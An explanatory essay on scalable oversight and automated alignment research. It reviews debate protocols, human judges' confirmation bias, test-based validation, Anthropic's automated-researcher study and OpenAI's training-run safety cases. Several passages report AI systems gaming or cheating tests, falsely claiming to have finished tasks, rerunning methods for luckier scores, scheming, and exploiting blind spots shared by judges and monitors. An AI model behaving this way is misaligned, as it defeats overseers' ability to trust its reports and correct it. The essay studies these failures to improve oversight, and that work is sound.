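People did far better with the AI's work in front of them than alone. In 10 of 12 comparisons they were also more accurate than the AI output they were judging, which is the paper's most encouraging result. Going higher than the critique of a critique brought little further benefit, and in three of the four rows people then got one to three fewer questions right. With 64 questions, each figure has a standard error of about six points, so falls or rises of this size could be chance. The researchers report no equal-effort votes here, so a simple vote among the AI's answers might have done as well.

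AI judges did worse. Across a range of models and tests, critiques of any order did not reliably improve on the models' first answers. On questions about common misconceptions that Gemma2 9B found difficult, a critique raised accuracy from 24.7% to 40.0%, but the critique of that critique lowered it to 34.7%. Qwen2.5 14B chose correctly 55.5% of the time when one of the two answers it was given was right, barely better than chance. When both were wrong, it found the right answer 1.1% of the time. These are small models from 2024, and current ones are probably better critics.

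Multiple-choice scores also don't show whether a judge found the real mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight research has this gap because it only tests whether judges reach the right verdict. Their data include arguments that correctly call a program faulty but blame the wrong part of it. A developer who relied on such an argument would reject the program and then fix the wrong part.

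### Errors that voting cannot remove

Repeated judging removes mistakes only if they vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time at random. A majority of three askings is wrong when two or three of the answers are wrong:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If a judge's mistakes are independent each time it is asked, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if the judge gets the same 10% of questions wrong every time, the error is systematic, and the rate stays at 10% however often the judge is asked. Real judges presumably make both kinds of mistake. If half of the 10% is systematic, a majority of three is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and asking more times can only bring that down towards 5%.

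Asking several people to judge the same work helps if they have different weaknesses, but giving them all the same AI assistance may make their weaknesses more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a tiny trial in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. All four found this easier than a full review, though the feedback included doubts about the critique's reliability. A trial on one paper proves nothing, but one would expect a narrower spread if the critique had drawn everyone's attention to the same points.

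Training also rewards answers that exploit a judge's blind spots. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that, as a result, mistakes in AI-written research will concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Debate depends on human judgement too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), rests partly on the assumption that people reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions debaters bring to them. Geoffrey Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a way to rely on a weaker assumption.

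In the theory of debate, a hard question splits into smaller ones, which split again until a person can answer them. If every question splits in two and this happens 20 times, there are about a million questions at the bottom, too many to ask. In the simplest kind of debate, two AI systems dispute one branch at each step, so the person only has to answer the one question they reach at the end.

Irving treats the person as an oracle, $H$, which takes a question $x$ and returns an answer, possibly a different one next time. Ideally the procedure would stay safe however the oracle erred, but Irving thinks that is too much to expect. He assumes instead that the person misjudges at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones:

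$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution, meaning a list of possible questions and how often each comes up. The debate then works as follows.

1. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions for rejection. The rule may mark at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions in $\mu$.
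3. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can overwrite the person's answer with any other answer.

If Alice is defending a false claim that would win only because the person judging gets certain questions wrong, Bob can mark those questions and overwrite the person's answers with the right ones. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers with wrong ones when Alice's claim is true. Irving shows that in equilibrium, when both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the claim survives an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors.

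Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and Alice has three lines of evidence, each sufficient to prove the claim. If each relies on a different 0.4% of the questions in $\mu$, Bob can spoil two of them but not all three, because that would take 1.2%. Alice wins with the remaining one. With only two lines of evidence, she would lose even though the claim was true.

Bob can't write the rule out in full because it has to cover every possible question. Irving's solution is to store a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the person, Cliff decides whether to reject the answer. The people running the debate reset Cliff after each decision so that it can't adapt as the debate goes on. They also try Cliff on a random sample of questions from $\mu$ to check that it doesn't reject too many. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, Cliff should reject at most about 100 in a sample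 of 10,000, allowing for sampling error. This check is easy to run because no person has to answer the sampled questions.

The stored copy comes from cross-examination, a technique introduced in response to debaters who won by using ambiguous language. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes it in an account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019. *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, notes that experiments with human debaters can't fully reproduce cross-examination, because nobody can save and reload a person's state of mind.

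Irving's proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and he points out gaps in it. Cliff would have to work out in advance which questions to reject, which could be very hard. With limited computing power, the debaters could handle only sets of errors that have a short description, and Irving was not confident about how much of the result would still hold.

### Which questions count?

The assumption about $\varepsilon$ means little until somebody specifies $\mu$. $\mu$ could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally get, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Irving stresses that these may be extremely different.

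If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the natural distribution, the person could misjudge every question in an unusual 0.5% of it and still be wrong less than 1% of the time overall, as the assumption requires. A debate that drew all its questions from that 0.5% would then get every answer wrong. More generally, if a debate draws only on a share $s$ of the natural distribution, its error rate can be as high as $\varepsilon/s$, up to a maximum of 100%. With $\varepsilon$ still at 1%, a debate limited to a tenth of the distribution could have an error rate of 10%.

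Bob's power to reject answers offers some protection, because Bob could mark the whole 0.5%. But Bob would then control every answer, and Alice could win only by finding evidence elsewhere. A developer could instead measure errors on the debate's own questions, which it can always collect by running the trained debaters. People would have little experience with such questions, though, so there would be less reason to trust that they answered 99% correctly.

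Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could verify $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many important questions have no known correct answers. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and time. This would give them some idea of $\varepsilon$ if they also knew $\mu$, though he conceded that $\mu$ is hard to know. Alternatively, they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option he said "isn't amazing".

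Dai's challenge mostly stands. Expert teams can reveal ordinary judges' mistakes only where the experts don't make the same mistakes. A developer that tunes $\varepsilon$ for useful progress learns how much protection it can have while still making that progress, which may be less protection than it needs.

Dai also raised a problem that Irving's reply did not address. Suppose the debate is about whether one computer program ever stops running, and $\mu$ covers all programs equally. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all the questions, so Bob could reject every one of them, and Alice would struggle to win without an independent proof. A debate about whether one new model is safe might face the same problem, because questions about that model are a tiny part of what people normally judge.

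Later theory is also limited by the human judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small changes in the judgements don't change the result. The protocol is provably optimal without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. Experiments on the mistakes people make when judging may therefore be more useful now than another protocol.

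### Judges who expect the model to be right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving a final estimate. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

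GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with its suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. They all spent roughly 16 hours each on research, but did no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did pick up some of the warning signs. But many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation that GPT-4 was right, which is a form of confirmation bias. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

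An earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5 gives some support to hearing both sides. The model alone scored 75%, people who only chatted with it scored 69%, and people who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds an exploratory finding that people who read both arguments deferred less to the model and did better on the questions it got wrong. It reports no significant improvement in overall accuracy.

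Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On the study's factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 turns against 5.6 for the others. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. That strategy helps less as models improve. If a person's knowledge is unrelated to the model's mistakes, someone who knows a fifth of the answers could raise a model's score from 75% to 80%, but from 98% only to 98.4%.

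These results bear directly on Irving's $\varepsilon$. If people's mistakes follow the model's, they will be concentrated where a debater defending a false claim needs them. The results also cast doubt on giving more weight to more confident judges, an idea AISI lists for study. However, the experiments used old models, lay judges and simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues caution that they reveal little about stronger methods such as multi-turn debate.

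Some newer evidence on debate is more favourable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes its title from its main result, which came from debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Results differed among the AI judges. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to about 79%, although the drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier tests of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the judge and the system it oversaw. In all four games, the success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger.

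## Whether tests alone can validate safety research done by AI

Critique and debate help people who have to read and judge AI work. A developer could avoid much of that reading by testing the results instead. AI research agents would invent and try out ways of training models to be safe, then hand over the methods that produced the best-behaved models. People would look at the test scores and wouldn't need to understand the methods.

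### Why the tests need their own argument

*Automation collapse*, a 2024 post that ends by inviting readers to join AISI's safety cases team, sorts plans for automating safety research into three levels:

1. People write the safety method, and AI systems fill in the details. In debate, for example, people set the rules and AI systems supply the arguments.
2. AI agents write the method, and people check how the resulting models do in tests.
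3. AI agents write the method, and people check the method and the reasoning behind it as well as the test results.

A developer could also skip checking the work and trust AI systems to know when they are right. The post leaves this option out because such trust would require more capable systems than most plans for automated safety research would start with.

Level 2 is attractive because nobody has to understand the method. The post describes an agent that can generate data, collect ratings from people and launch training runs, along with a set of tests for whatever it builds. If one of the agent's methods passes, a developer who wants to be as confident in it as in a method designed by people can work out what the agent did and why it should be safe, but that is level 3. Otherwise, the developer needs a good reason to believe that the agent, workspace and tests together yield safe models.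 A developer with such a reason has in effect designed a safety method and left the details to AI, which is level 1. Level 2 therefore collapses into level 1 or level 3, which is the collapse the post's title refers to.

Because the tests may not be fully reliable, some plans limit how hard the agent can optimise against them. Someone still has to explain why the limit is tight enough.

A plan that relies on tests alone may still be a good plan, and much faster than doing the research by hand. But it deserves the same scrutiny as a method people wrote, including a written safety case. Safety-critical industries used such cases long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The safety case would have to show that the tests would catch an unsafe model or training method if the agent produced one. It would also have to address known problems,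 such as systematic errors by human judges and a series of steps that each look harmless but add up to something harmful.

A developer that can make this case should also ask whether it needs so much automation. If the tests rely on the agent's skill at building honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave, people could instead set up a fixed contest in which one model rewrites scenarios until another misbehaves. This might work with weaker models and would be easier to analyse and contain. A reply under the post concedes that a simpler design may not always exist.

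### How a good test can mislead

An illustration with invented numbers shows why a good score isn't enough. An agent tries 1,000 safety methods, of which 10 are safe. A test passes every safe method and only 2% of the unsafe ones:

$$990 \times 0.02 = 19.8 \qquad \frac{19.8}{19.8 + 10} \approx 0.66$$

About two thirds of the methods that pass are unsafe, even though the test rejects 98% of unsafe methods. This share depends heavily on how many of the 1,000 methods are safe. If 500 were safe, only about 2% of those that passed would be unsafe. But the developer doesn't know how many are safe, and the number is likely to be low if the problem is hard.

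For 95% of the passing methods to be safe, the test could pass no more than about one in 1,900 unsafe methods. To show with 95% confidence that a test is that good, the developer would have to run it on roughly 5,600 methods known to be unsafe without passing any of them.

Adding a second test helps if the two tests make different mistakes. If the second test also passes 2% of the unsafe methods, independently of the first, fewer than one unsafe method is likely to pass both, and 96% of the methods that pass both are safe. If the same 20 unsafe methods pass both tests, the second test adds nothing. The developer can't tell which is the case from the scores of the 1,000 methods, because it doesn't know which methods are unsafe. It has to explain what the tests miss and why, which is the argument the post asks for.

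### Does reading the method escape the problem?

One reader restated the post's argument more simply. A developer can learn whether a process for making models is safe only by studying the plan or by running the process and examining the results. If it relies on the results, it also needs an argument for why they show that the process is safe. Even if the results include a written explanation, the developer needs some prior reason to think that an explanation is right if a person accepts it, and the explanation may be unlike anything that person has judged before.

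Another commenter tentatively suggested that level 3 therefore also reduces to level 1. That seems correct in that people have to supply some argument of their own at every level. But reading can catch problems that tests miss. If readers spotted half of the 20 unsafe methods in the illustration and rejected none of the safe ones, the unsafe share would fall from two thirds to a half. How much reading helps depends on how good the readers are, and the experiments in which people judged GPT-4's answers are not encouraging.

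An agent can also mislead readers into rejecting a good model. In the post's example, a model is mostly aligned, but people can trick it with the right wording. An agent might reword a harmless request until the model misbehaved, then present this as natural behaviour. The misbehaviour would be real but poor evidence that the model had bad intentions, and a reviewer would have to know how the agent had found the wording to see this.

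### Research without an answer key

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of AISI, May 2026) explains why errors might get past both tests and readers. It argues that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, they could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment that the next model is safe.

The paper calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people err in a consistent direction when judging them. One probable example is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model implies about a much larger one.

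Many tasks in safety research require judgement because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't put a model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests, and judge how far the results carry over to real situations. Even routine work by agents involves judgement. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret the response.

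Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but the paper gives four reasons why mistakes by AI researchers would be harder to catch. First, training steers agents toward mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Second, agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, which could let the model infer that it is being tested. Third, later solutions may rest on arguments that nobody can follow. Fourth, agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

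Reviewers can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The paper predicts that errors will become harder to spot, but it reports no experiment comparing the errors of human and AI safety researchers.

The paper also describes how an assessment can be wrong even if every piece of research behind it is sound. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If all ten share an assumption about how models work, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

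Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Before the papers, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the successor isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. All ten are reassuring. If they are independent, the chance of scheming falls to

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{1 + 0.5^{10}} \approx 0.1\%$$

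Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whatever the successor was like. The chance of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1} \approx 9\%$$

That is more than 90 times higher. Another thousand papers with the same assumption would leave it at about 9%, so the speed of AI researchers does not help here.

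Debate doesn't obviously solve this problem. It usually breaks a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. The paper suggests borrowing from forecasting and existing safety case methods, which can map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. It also proposes having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check more easily.

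In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose an overconfident assessment. But if a developer deploys a misaligned model because of one, the model may cause harm before anyone corrects the mistake.

### The case for automating it anyway

Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), though he considers failure "unfortunately plausible". He starts with how people check different kinds of research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean and test their interpretations with more experiments. To check conceptual research, such as philosophy or overall safety strategy, people can do little except think and argue.

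Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in the second group, with biology and physics. People have a good record of judging that kind of work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the remaining problems, because they want to automate other sciences too. He also only requires the agents to match top human experts, so people don't yet need to evaluate superhuman research.

People have a poor record of judging conceptual research, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy suggest. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first and using it to improve how people check conceptual work. Agents could run many experiments on debate and similar methods, study how models behave in situations where nobody can grade them, and examine the models' internals. This would give people more reason to trust an agent on questions where they can't judge its answers directly.

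He accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much help from AI, at least for models at the level of human experts. The AISI paper is much less confident about this step, and its point about correlated evidence is strong, because having more experiments makes it harder to combine them.

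But Carlsmith is right that experiments can help, and the AISI paper proposes several. In one, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. In another, people without specialist knowledge would judge work that experts could check. These experiments would measure how often reviewers are fooled, which most of this debate has no data on.

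### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest experiment so far supports Carlsmith's view of work with measurable goals. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to harmful requests.

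For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their findings. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

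$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore score 0.5. The program combined the test scores using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

In all ten cases the top method also improved the model on a test the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in open-ended conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Results from training against only one test did not carry over. The fixes were partial, though. In two comparisons on flattery, the full set-up achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

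The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was unfair. The people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. In a better-matched comparison, the researchers gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

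The researchers confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 was a method that the study reported as best.

This is level 2 research, since agents wrote the methods and the winners were chosen by test results, though it has some features of level 3. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that a person could follow it, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the conversations. If Claude models share a blind spot, several of these checks could miss the same problem. The public tests give some protection because other researchers wrote them and they are partly scored by fixed rules.

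The measurable targets leave out a lot. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed or built a test for, and some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. The study didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Its check for lost abilities was also fairly loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but still passed because drops of that size were within the margin of error.

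Another experiment comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so this is weaker evidence than results on the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to alignment problems that public tests or automated audits can measure.

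### Safety cases for training runs

The companies have started to accept that they need an argument as well as test scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they gain abilities.

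The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines. Agents and people would both review the training data. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits that block a run if exceeded. Automated graders would not have access to the model's chain of thought. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

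According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misaligned model has contributed to, including data it generated and answers it graded, so they can undo some of the damage when a flaw passes from one model to the next.

Most of these are precautions and kinds of evidence, but a safety case also has to explain why they are enough together. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but did not think completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

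*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) argues that applying the usual engineering methods to AI systems runs into unsolved scientific questions. An engineer first has to draw a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, nobody is responsible for some of the risks, and if it is too large, the engineer has to answer for things outside anyone's control. The boundary is especially hard to draw for a model that helps train its successor. A safety case that covers only the model leaves out what it passes on, while one that includes its successors has to cover systems that don't exist yet.

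OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on October 1, three days after publishing the guidelines. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company had tightened security and cut off internet access for the training. METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company also has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. This tests the containment directly but provides less evidence about how a model would behave with more freedom.

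OpenAI's leaders have since proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards requiring a company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.
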